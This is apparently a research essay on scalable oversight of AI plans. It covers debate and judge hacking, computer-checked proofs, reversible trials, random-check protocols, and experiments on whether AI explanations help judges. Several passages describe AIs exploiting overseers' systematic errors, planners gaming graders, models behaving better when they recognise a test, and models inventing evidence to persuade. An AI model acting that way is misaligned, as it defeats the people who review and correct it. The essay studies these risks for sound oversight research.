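These guarantees depend on the people who judge the final claims. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) distinguishes random errors, which a method can reduce by asking more often, from systematic errors, which remain however often it asks. Repeating an experiment likewise does not expose a mistaken assumption that every run shares.

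Systematic errors are especially dangerous in a debate because the debaters influence which question the judge has to answer. Suppose judges are always wrong about only 1% of the simple questions that can end a debate. If one debater can steer the debate to any of 300 such questions, there is about a 95% chance that the judges are wrong about at least one, which is all she needs to win.

Exploiting judges' errors in this way is called judge hacking. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata (2026) think it crucial that judges perform well on the worst claims a debater can reach, and they propose diverse juries as a remedy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise this argument in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

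A jury helps if its members are wrong about different things. If each of three jurors is wrong about a separate random 1% of questions, the majority is wrong about only 3 in 10,000. The chance that at least one of Alice's 300 questions would fool the jury is then about 9%, compared with 95% for a single juror. Jurors with the same blind spots would not give this protection. As this predicts, Carro and colleagues found that larger panels did not help when the judges were copies of one AI model and most had been given the same false belief. It is still unclear whether jurors should discuss a case before voting, how much weight to give the more confident ones, and whether to combine people with AIs.

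Some final questions may also be safer than others. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that judges tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical or concrete evidence, although the sample was small.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from AISI, lists what researchers still need before they can rely on debate to reward the right behaviour. The list includes good human judgements, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and some guarantee that training explores enough possible strategies. Even with all of these, the safety case covers only low-stakes settings, where no single mistake does great harm, so it does not cover choosing a test that decides whether dangerous models are released.

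### Evidence that overlaps

The evidence for a plan rarely proves that it will succeed, whereas arithmetic settles the number of primes below a million. The case for the cheaper test would normally consist of several results, each making it somewhat more likely that the test works. *AI safety via debate* acknowledges that many judgements combine several lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one. One AI can summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the parts combine like numbers in a sum, but the researchers were unsure whether it works in general.

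Results that rest on the same evidence provide less support together than they seem to, and a debate that follows one line of evidence may not reveal this. Suppose Alice has three results that each favour the cheaper test by 4 to 1, but all three come from trials with the same few planted faults. Bob could challenge each result in turn, and the head of safety would find nothing wrong with any of them, because the mistake is in treating them as independent.

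Barnes and Christiano dealt with a similar problem by having debaters give each probability on the assumption that certain earlier answers are correct. Bob could then say that the second result favours the test by 4 to 1 on its own, but adds almost nothing once the head of safety has counted the first. This identifies the real disagreement, but someone still has to judge how much the two results overlap, because the company's records may not show it.

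The prover-estimator protocol allows for such dependence by having Bob estimate the probability of every combination of true and false claims. The researchers' upper bound on the computing power he needs includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims, which is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. The protocol also requires a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding the larger claim from the smaller ones, such as going by the majority of studies. There is no agreed rule for deciding from a handful of overlapping results whether a safety test will work on a more capable model. Bowkis and colleagues think debate may not work for automated alignment research because debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

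## The view that proofs, tests and origins should replace persuasion

Even in a debate, the winner is whoever convinces a person. Some researchers would rather rely on things that eloquence cannot change, such as a computer-checked proof, a trial result, or knowledge of how the AI came to write the plan. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) take the most radical position in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that a hostile AI could easily manipulate people's beliefs and manufacture evidence, so mathematical proof is the only information that deserves absolute trust.

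### Proofs that a computer checks

In their proposal, people write a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do or must never do. An AI writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. Separate software, called a proof checker, then confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The AI may help with the specification, but it must not write the checker.

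Checking a proof is quick, and a checker for ordinary mathematics can be as short as 300 lines of code. Its result does not depend on whether the AI that wrote the proof has bad aims. Tegmark and Omohundro would design hardware, such as DNA synthesis machines, to run only when given a proof of safety. They also think proof is necessary, because a computer has finitely many states. If no proof exists that it cannot do a certain harmful thing, there must be some way to make it do that thing, and a capable AI may find it.

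In November 2026 mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on the basis of such checks. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used Claude to produce the proof and released it with a four-page note as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he said he was publishing before he had mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes another mathematician, Daniel Litt, who thought the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" although no human yet understood it.

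The Lean and Mathlib communities published the certificate a day after the release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis was correct, that the code compiled and proved that exact statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof, so nobody had to find an explanation convincing. Sutherland (2026) recorded many of the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules of the code compiled, and one checker checked the whole proof in under half an hour.

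Proofs of this kind used to take too much work for most purposes. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Proof checkers can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean accepted an AI-assisted false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, reports that Lean's developers fixed the bug within an hour of hearing of it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reassurance that programmers have written checkers in several languages and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. But the false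 disproof also passed a slightly outdated version of the main external checker, through an unrelated bug. Two unrelated bugs rarely affect the same honest proof, but an AI that searches for anything the checkers will accept could find a false proof that exploits both. For the Riemann proof, the communities also used two checkers that have been mathematically proved unable to accept a false proof.

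### Whether the proof is about the right thing

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, which may not be what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The Lean version in the post looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody could prove it. A mistake that made a statement easier to prove than the intended one would be more dangerous, because the checker would accept the proof.

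The post also discusses 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. A similar dispute concerns OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critic's blog post, raises an objection that rerunning the checker could not settle: the theorem establishes a weaker kind of existence than the official prize problem requires.

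The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of it more than a year before the proof existed, and experts had vetted the version in Mathlib. Stating the Hodge conjecture takes more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, and someone has to read those lines before we can trust that a formal proof proves the conjecture.

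Plans are even harder to verify, because a proof about a plan needs a formal model of the part of the world where the plan will operate. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that someone must still convince him that the model matches the world. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) makes the same point about computer chips. Engineers routinely prove properties of a chip's design, but the proof applies to the manufactured chip only as far as the design represents it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable models of how AI affects its surroundings as a research aim and calls them challenging to construct.

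Some requirements for robots and other machines are easy to state, such as speed limits and boundaries they must not cross. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) contrasts these with the intent behind a new instruction. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that no specification of an ambiguous concept such as harm can be complete. Even Galois, which sells formal verification, suggests in *Specifications Don't Exist* that very few real systems can have a good specification, though verifying a system that has one is "not difficult, merely expensive".

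According to a reply in the discussion *limitations on formal verification for ai safety*, engineers can design systems to be verifiable and need not verify whatever already exists, and physicists know the basic laws governing everyday matter. The first point is good for software, where a company can refuse to run anything without a proof. The second helps less, because nobody can calculate from the laws of physics how a hospital will respond to a new drug policy.

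For the cheaper safety test, the agent could probably prove that its marking program adds up the scores correctly. It could not prove that a high-scoring AI model will never deceive anyone, because nobody has written an adequate formal definition of deception or a formal model of the people the AI will deal with.

### Trials that people can reverse

The company could instead try the plan in a way it can reverse. For the next ten models, it could run both tests and release only the models that pass both. This would take an extra afternoon per model, but the slow test would still be in place if the faster one turned out not to work. Staff would have to plant faults in some of the models, because agreement between the tests on harmless models is no evidence that the faster test catches faults.

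A trial's result depends on what the plan does, however well the AI has argued for it. Suppose a good plan passes a certain trial 95% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. One success favours the plan by about 3 to 1, and four independent successes favour it by about 100 to 1, which is more than the little over 40 to 1 that the head of safety needed. The AI could still influence the outcome by suggesting trials that its plan is likely to pass, so someone else should choose them.

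This works only for harms that the trial can reveal. If a plan causes an accident once in 1,000 uses, a trial of 300 uses will show no accident 74% of the time, but a million uses would cause about 1,000 accidents. Some harms take longer to appear than any trial lasts, as when a building material is safe for a year but gives off toxic dust after twenty. Others depend on scale. A scheme for trading shares can make money with small sums and lose it with large ones, because large orders move the price. Bad plans with any of these three kinds of harm pass the trial nearly as often as good plans do, so the ratio is close to 1.

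Some plans cannot be undone once tried. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies. It can test the model privately first, but Tegmark and Omohundro point out that passing tests for known risks is necessary but not sufficient for safety. An AI may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

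### Random questions with known error rates

When a trial is too dangerous and a full proof is impossible, a person can still check parts of a claim at random. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out what such checks can guarantee. In computer science, an interactive proof is an exchange where a weak verifier questions a much more powerful prover. The paper puts a person in the verifier's place and allows for the person's mistakes.

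The main example is an AI that proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Before asking anything, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, for example that a given speaker's two sessions do not overlap. The organiser then draws one requirement at random and asks the AI for the relevant records and times, which must match the originals. If the list has J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each draw has at least a 1 in J chance of exposing a broken requirement, whatever the AI says.

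More generally, let p be the smallest chance that a check exposes a false claim if the person carries it out correctly, and let c be the smallest chance that the person does so. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most 1 − cp. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check, and accepts it only after n passed checks, where n is large enough that:

(1 − cp)ⁿ ≤ δ

Here δ (delta) is the risk of false acceptance that the person chose beforehand. Zhang and colleagues proved that the person will accept a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the AI adapts its answers to everything the person has asked. If the AI answers each question adequately with probability at least a, and the person has time for n checks, the person will accept a true claim with probability at least (ac)ⁿ.

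The table applies these formulas with δ set to 5%, for an AI that always answers adequately.

| Chance that a correct check exposes a false claim | Chance that the person checks correctly | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 299 | 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 100% | 29 | 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 29 | 75% |
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 31 | 20% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 5 | 77% |

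In the top row, the organiser would do better to check all 100 requirements once. As with long arguments in a debate, random questions save work only when a false claim would fail many of the possible checks. The person doing the checking must also be careful, because a true claim has to pass every check, and one mistaken rejection ends the review.

Several small checks can be more reliable than a single thorough one. Zhang and colleagues give the example of checking the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. In their example, a person who recalculates the whole product has about a 94% chance of doing it perfectly, which would expose any error, so a wrong product could pass about 6% of the time. Five quick random checks, each with at least a one in two chance of exposing a wrong product, reduce this to about 3%. The researchers assumed the figures for human reliability, and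 their experiments used AI models in place of people.

The guarantee holds only if the claim is definitely true or false and does not change during the review. Someone must also know p and c, or safe lower limits for them, and these values must hold even when the AI words its answers to confuse. Clarifying questions do not count as evidence, however reassuring the answers are. The person may follow up on suspicious answers, but must keep asking random questions often enough to preserve a known chance of catching a false claim.

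A 5% risk of false acceptance may also be too high. In the table's third row, acceptance is guaranteed to favour a true claim by only about 15 to 1 (75/5), but the head of safety needed 40 to 1. Reaching 40 to 1 would take a δ below 2% and more checks.

The head of safety could use this method to check the agent's records, for example by comparing a random sample of test results with the originals. But the claim that the cheaper test will work on a more capable model has no complete list of requirements, so nobody can say how likely a random question is to show that the claim is false.

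### Plans written to please a grader

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that much of this effort addresses a problem that developers should not create. He criticised designs in which one part of an AI proposes plans solely to get high grades from another part or from a person. The planner can then raise its grades by exploiting the grader's mistakes, which sets the two against each other.

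He illustrates this with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. One possible child cares about working hard, while another cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard. At first they behave alike. As the second child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates his days higher when he spends them near the gym. If he became clever enough, he could find an argument so persuasive that she would give him top marks for anything. The first child could find such an argument too, but has no reason to look for one.

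Turner accepts that some bad judgement does little harm in ordinary choices. Someone choosing among three research projects in a bad mood may pick a slightly worse one. The danger comes from searching a vast number of plans for the highest grade, which favours the plans that the grader overrates most, as in the earlier model of picking the best-looking plan. Turner doesn't think making the grader cleverer along with the planner would help. In his view, checking a plan is no longer easier than devising it once the planner knows how the grader decides and designs the plan around that.

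Turner objects to an AI that aims at grades when it makes decisions. He does not rule out using grades in training, which might produce an AI that cares about the work itself. But then somebody has to find out which kind of AI the training produced, and the two kinds may behave alike at first, as the two children do. The company must also decide whether to carry out each plan, whatever the AI's motives. Some evaluation is therefore unavoidable, and Turner's argument is better read as a reason to make the planner search less hard for the evaluator's mistakes. A reviewer who misses most subtle errors is much safer with a planner that makes them by accident than with one that looks for errors the reviewer will miss.

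### Trusting the planner's record

A company can record facts about an agent that don't depend on its motives or on how well it writes, such as how many drafts it wrote, whether it had seen the reviewers' earlier decisions, and whether its training rewarded approval. These facts help show how easily a bad plan could have come with an equally good argument. The agent must not be able to edit the records.

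A record of results is more direct evidence. People trust an experienced surgeon's recommendation without following the reasoning, because earlier patients recovered. If 50 of an AI's plans have all worked, and the next is of the same kind, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 6%. That may be good enough for changes to a website, but not for a plan whose failure would be a disaster. Zhang and colleagues also note that methods calibrated on past cases depend on how well those cases represent the new ones.

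Success on easy tasks is weak evidence that an AI will do well on hard ones because, as one of Carlsmith's readers pointed out, an AI that produces whatever looks good to people also does well on easy tasks. Suppose an AI that aims to do the work well succeeds on 98% of easy tasks, and one that aims only for approval succeeds on 97%. A run of 100 successes is then less than three times as likely from the first AI as from the second.

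The company can make the record more informative by including difficult tasks whose answers it knows but the AI does not, especially tasks where cheating would have looked like success. It should also start a new record after further training, because the old one describes a different version of the model. The agent that proposed the cheaper test may have made hundreds of good changes to software, but people could check those changes by running the software.

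## Do explanations help judges tell right answers from wrong ones?

People cannot judge every plan by trials, proofs and records, so someone often has to read the AI's argument and decide. Leike expects a good explanation to make that easier, because the reader can check the steps. Wentworth thinks an AI that writes for approval will make good and bad plans look much the same. Explanations should improve judges' ability to tell good plans from bad ones (discrimination, or d′) if Leike is right, but mostly lower their threshold for accepting a plan if Wentworth is. Researchers can test this by changing only the argument that comes with an answer.

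### The same answers with and without explanations

The most controlled test so far uses AI models as judges. Cai and colleagues showed 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The questions concerned medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. Of the 180 answers in the main set, all from GPT-5.4 mini, 84 were right and 96 were mistakes the model had actually made.

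The judges assessed each answer alone and with several kinds of supporting text, each 80 to 100 words long. In the plain version, GPT-5.4 mini explained why the answer was right. The step-by-step version gave the reasoning that had led the model to its answer. For the persuasive version, the model rewrote that reasoning using one of 41 techniques, ranging from citing experts to flattery and threats.

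| Average of 14 judges | No explanation | Plain | Step-by-step | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |
| Change in threshold (c) | | −0.39 | −0.45 | −0.39 |

Judges rejected wrong answers less often when they saw explanations. The rejection rate fell by 12.7 points with plain explanations, 13.8 with step-by-step reasoning and 12.5 with persuasive text. The judges also accepted more of the right answers. Of the 14 models, 12 lowered their threshold for accepting an answer. Average d′, which measures how well judges tell right answers from wrong ones, rose by less than 0.1, too little to distinguish from no change.

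Overall accuracy only fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and the gains nearly offset the losses. If nine in ten of the answers had been right, plain explanations would have raised accuracy from 73% to 82%.

Approval from these judges was weak evidence that an answer was right. Without explanations, they accepted 77% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, and plain explanations reduced it to about 1.2. But when a judge rejected an answer despite reading a plausible case for it, the rejection was stronger evidence that the answer was wrong. The judges rejected wrong answers 1.8 times as often as right ones without explanations, and 2.4 times as often with plain ones.

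Cai and colleagues used two controls to find out what had moved the threshold. The first was empty text that mentioned careful examination and visual evidence but nothing specific to the question. It made the judges slightly stricter, by 0.08, so the mere presence of an explanation had not caused the shift. The second was a real explanation taken from a different question of the same type. It made every judge stricter, by 0.95 on average, and raised the rejection rate for right answers by 30.7 points. The judges evidently read the explanations and noticed when one did not support the answer, but they were much worse at noticing when an explanation that did support the answer did not fit the picture.

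Across the 41 techniques, text with more persuasive rhetoric misled the judges no more than text with less. The step-by-step reasoning was how GPT-5.4 mini had arrived at a wrong answer, and it misled the judges at least as much as the text written to persuade them. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) reports that models asked to explain a wrong answer often reframe the question and select details that favour the answer, and that both people and AI judges can find these explanations convincing.

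Two of the 14 models did not fit the pattern. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without explanations and slightly more with them. The content of an explanation hardly affected it, since its threshold was nearly the same with a plausible explanation as with the empty text. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was better at telling right answers from wrong ones when it saw plain explanations. It rejected 38.5% of wrong answers instead of 28.1%, and 16.7% of right answers instead of 22.6%, which raised its d′ from about 0.2 to 0.7. Leike would hope for this result from every judge. But explanations made Luna accept more wrong answers on a separate set of questions about objects in pictures.

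Explanations also led judges to reject fewer wrong answers to questions they could usually answer themselves. Gemini 3 Flash answered 74% of the main questions correctly on its own, more than any other judge, yet plain explanations lowered the share of wrong answers it rejected from 41% to 33%. Cai and colleagues also paired deliberately wrong answers with 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time. Persuasive explanations lowered the share of these wrong answers that judges rejected from 84% to 77%.

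When Cai and colleagues told ten of the models to be conservative about accepting answers, they rejected about a quarter more wrong answers on average. The effect varied, with one model gaining 22.7 points and another losing one point. Telling the models to work out their own answer first helped about half as much.

These results may exaggerate the problem for plans. Everything the judges needed was in the picture, so an explanation could only point to evidence already there. By contrast, the ten pages about the cheaper safety test contain facts the head of safety would not otherwise have. Cai and colleagues also set the judges to do as little reasoning as each system allowed, but explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers when they asked the judges to reason before giving a verdict.

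### People deciding with an AI's help

In experiments on people, researchers usually show an AI's recommended answer and compare decisions made with and without its reasons. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked students to choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a paragraph or a heat map of the parts of the image that most affected the AI's answer. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after students saw the AI's answer, and was 49% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after they saw the answer, but rose after they saw the explanation.

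In the second experiment, 100 students, split into five groups of 20, each solved ten puzzles. One group had no help, and the other four had help from an AI that was wrong on four of the ten puzzles. Cohen and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, students who read written explanations rejected its answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who instead saw the probability the AI gave to each possible answer.

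That is 13 cases out of 80 compared with 30. Despite this seemingly large gap, the differences in recovery among the four groups with AI help narrowly missed the usual .05 standard of statistical significance (p = .055), and the groups' overall accuracy did not differ reliably. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI systems, so one group may have faced more tempting mistakes than the other.

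In the paper's first abstract, Cohen, Feng and Bloch made a bolder claim. They described a "Persuasion Paradox" in which fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without reliably making them more accurate. They also wrote that explanations substantially reduced people's ability to recover from the AI's errors on the visual puzzles. The revised paper no longer includes the paradox. Because each group had only 20 people, the results are compatible with a large effect or with almost none.

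In a larger experiment, *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,855 diagnostic decisions from 257 medical students. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it when the AI was wrong. They would reduce overall accuracy only if they lowered it by more than about 17 points in the cases where the AI was wrong. A hospital's overall results could therefore improve while its doctors caught fewer of the AI's mistakes.

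The experiment most similar to approving plans took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects that address social problems. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 other screeners assessed 48 proposals from a health equity competition. Some worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and some also saw its reasons. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that the recommendations alone improved decisions. Adding reasons made the screeners follow the advice more often, including when it was wrong, but did not improve their decisions.

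Before today's language models, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) had already reported that explanations made people rely more on an AI's recommendations, even when the recommendations were wrong. It suggested, among other things, showing people the AI's answer only after they had given their own, which is similar to the instruction that helped some of the AI judges.

### Explanations that readers can check

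Cohen and colleagues got a very different result when they replaced the visual puzzles with logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers and was again right on six questions out of ten.

| | AI's answer only | AI's answer and its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% |
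| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |

The students improved on both measures, whereas a lower threshold alone would have made them worse at recovering from the AI's mistakes. They also did better than the AI, which scored 60%. Explanations written by human experts helped less, and students who read them had an overall accuracy of 55.5%.

Readers can compare an explanation of an LSAT question with the question's text line by line, but a paragraph about a pattern of shapes is harder to follow and match to the grid. Cohen and colleagues think this may account for the difference, but they changed the AI and the style of explanation along with the task, so they cannot tell which change mattered. The paper also gives identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy on the LSAT questions, which is probably a copying error.

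Other researchers have designed explanations to be easier to check. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) tested three interactive ways of presenting a model's reasoning. People verified the reasoning faster and more accurately with these than with the usual block of text. This comparison does not measure how well they would have done without an explanation.

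In a manufacturing task described in *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024), experts who received explanations with the AI's verdicts had a median error rate one-fifth that of experts who received only the verdicts. A product inspector can check an explanation by looking at the product.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a score for how well a model's justifications help readers recognise both its right answers and its wrong ones. Rewriting the justifications to include relevant outside information raised the score. The results also suggest that more capable models are more persuasive, but that their errors are no easier to detect. Most of this evidence comes from AI raters, and a small human study confirmed that they were a reasonable substitute for human readers.

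People also judge an argument better when they already know something about the subject. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked students questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. An AI adviser then gave its answer to five of them. Some students could discuss each question with it for up to five minutes, while others saw only a sentence stating the supposedly correct answer. The table covers cases where a student had answered confidently, the AI disagreed, and nobody told the student afterwards who was right.

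| Students who accepted the AI's answer | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| After a bare statement | 25% | 32% |
| After a conversation | 81% | 48% |

Students who had a conversation could tell good advice from bad, with a d′ of about 0.9, while those who saw only the statement could not. But the conversation group was also readier to accept any advice, and accepted 48% of the bad advice, compared with 32% in the statement-only group. With the same d′, a threshold strict enough to keep false acceptances at 32% would have let them accept about 68% of the good advice. An argument can therefore make a judge both more discerning and too lenient, and the judge needs a stricter threshold to get the benefit.

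Jones and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the gap was much smaller on the first question that students discussed (65% versus 59%). On the last question, the AI always argued against a correct answer that the student had given with about 95% confidence. It still persuaded 42% of the students who talked to it, compared with 17% of those who saw the bare statement.

The same experiment tested whether people learn from an adviser's record. When students found out the right answer after each conversation, an adviser that had been right four times in a row persuaded 67% of them on the last question, and one that had been wrong four times persuaded 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company that wants to rely on an AI's record needs to check the results and show them to the people who judge the AI's plans.

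Even a judge that checks a claim may not act on what it finds. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges tools to inspect another AI's work, for example by running code or querying a database. They then added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note gave no reasons, yet it overturned up to 40% of a judge's previously correct verdicts. When one of the two Claude models tested was misled, it had usually checked the work and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the supposed expert.

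### Whether truth persuades better

Jones and colleagues found no evidence that true conclusions were easier to argue for than false ones on the questions that students were least sure about. People are most likely to ask for advice on questions of this kind. In the first experiment, the AI persuaded 76% of students on the last question when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be chance. If true conclusions were much easier to argue for, an AI's success in convincing people would be evidence that it was right.

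In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues compared AI with human advisers on questions that people had answered confidently. The human advisers persuaded 65% of people when they argued for the right answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one. GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%, respectively. Being right seems to have helped the human advisers more than it helped GPT-5, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

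The human advisers were least convincing when they argued for a wrong answer they had not chosen themselves. They persuaded only 26% of people in that case, compared with 43% when they had originally chosen the wrong answer. An adviser who is sincerely wrong may therefore be harder to resist than one who is pretending. Students in the first experiment also had trouble telling error from deceit. When they rated why an unhelpful AI had been wrong, they thought honest mistakes and instructions to mislead were about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed it to mislead.

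Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether truth has a persuasive advantage in a study of 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false, so an AI that argued against one was usually right. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

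| | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, arguments for the true side were no more persuasive on average than arguments for the false side, and participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them. But large changes in belief were more common among people who heard the true side. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it, a ratio of a little over 2 to 1.

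Telling the model to use only accurate arguments made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories, but had little effect on how well it refuted them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it made no real attempt to do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented the facts. It was also less persuasive when it did try. The instruction can only remove falsehoods that the model can identify, so it would not help with an AI that is unknowingly wrong, and a deceptive AI could ignore it.

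Accurate claims can still mislead. In the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, it still raised belief in the theories by an average of 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. Costello and colleagues think the AI emphasised suggestive facts and left out their context. A reader who checked each sentence would find little wrong, as with the agent that left out what sort of models had taken its test.

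In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues tried newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently train a capable model to resist such instructions, but most had not.

After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected its false claims. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. These corrections were possible because the facts about well-known conspiracy theories are public. But if an AI's mistaken safety argument convinces everyone at a company, nobody there will know that it needs correcting.

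The amount of information an AI provides may matter more to its persuasiveness than whether the information is true. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied its methods, it still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed.

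The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

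Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary the number of claims on its own, and they do not know why more claims are more persuasive. A longer list may be more likely to include something that matters to the listener, or people may take its length as a sign of a strong case. That inference is mistaken when an AI can find dozens of claims for either side.

The AI's effect on participants' opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later. The decline would come too late to help a head of safety who has to decide within a week.

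### Puzzles in which the right argument wins

Psychologists who study reasoning have found conditions in which people are much harder to mislead. One of them, Hugo Mercier, argues that people are careless about the arguments they produce but more demanding about the ones they hear. This puzzle is typical of the research. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person?

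Most people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The correct answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Few people think of this argument, but most can follow it.

Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Mercier (2014) gave people arguments against their own answers to problems of this kind. Many who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while hardly anyone switched from right to wrong. The arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and this did not depend on how confident the arguments sounded.

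Groups can do well for the same reason. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave students a puzzle in which they had to choose which cards to turn over to test an "if–then" rule. Only 9% of students working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups. A member who sees why a card matters can show the others.

This happens mainly in mathematics, logic and similar problems, where someone can demonstrate the answer. According to Patrick Laughlin, a psychologist who studied group problem-solving, a demonstration requires that the group agree on what counts as a correct solution and have enough information to reach one. The members who are wrong must also be able to recognise the solution when they hear it, and the member who is right must have the ability, time and motivation to explain it. On questions of taste or policy, groups tend to go with the majority.

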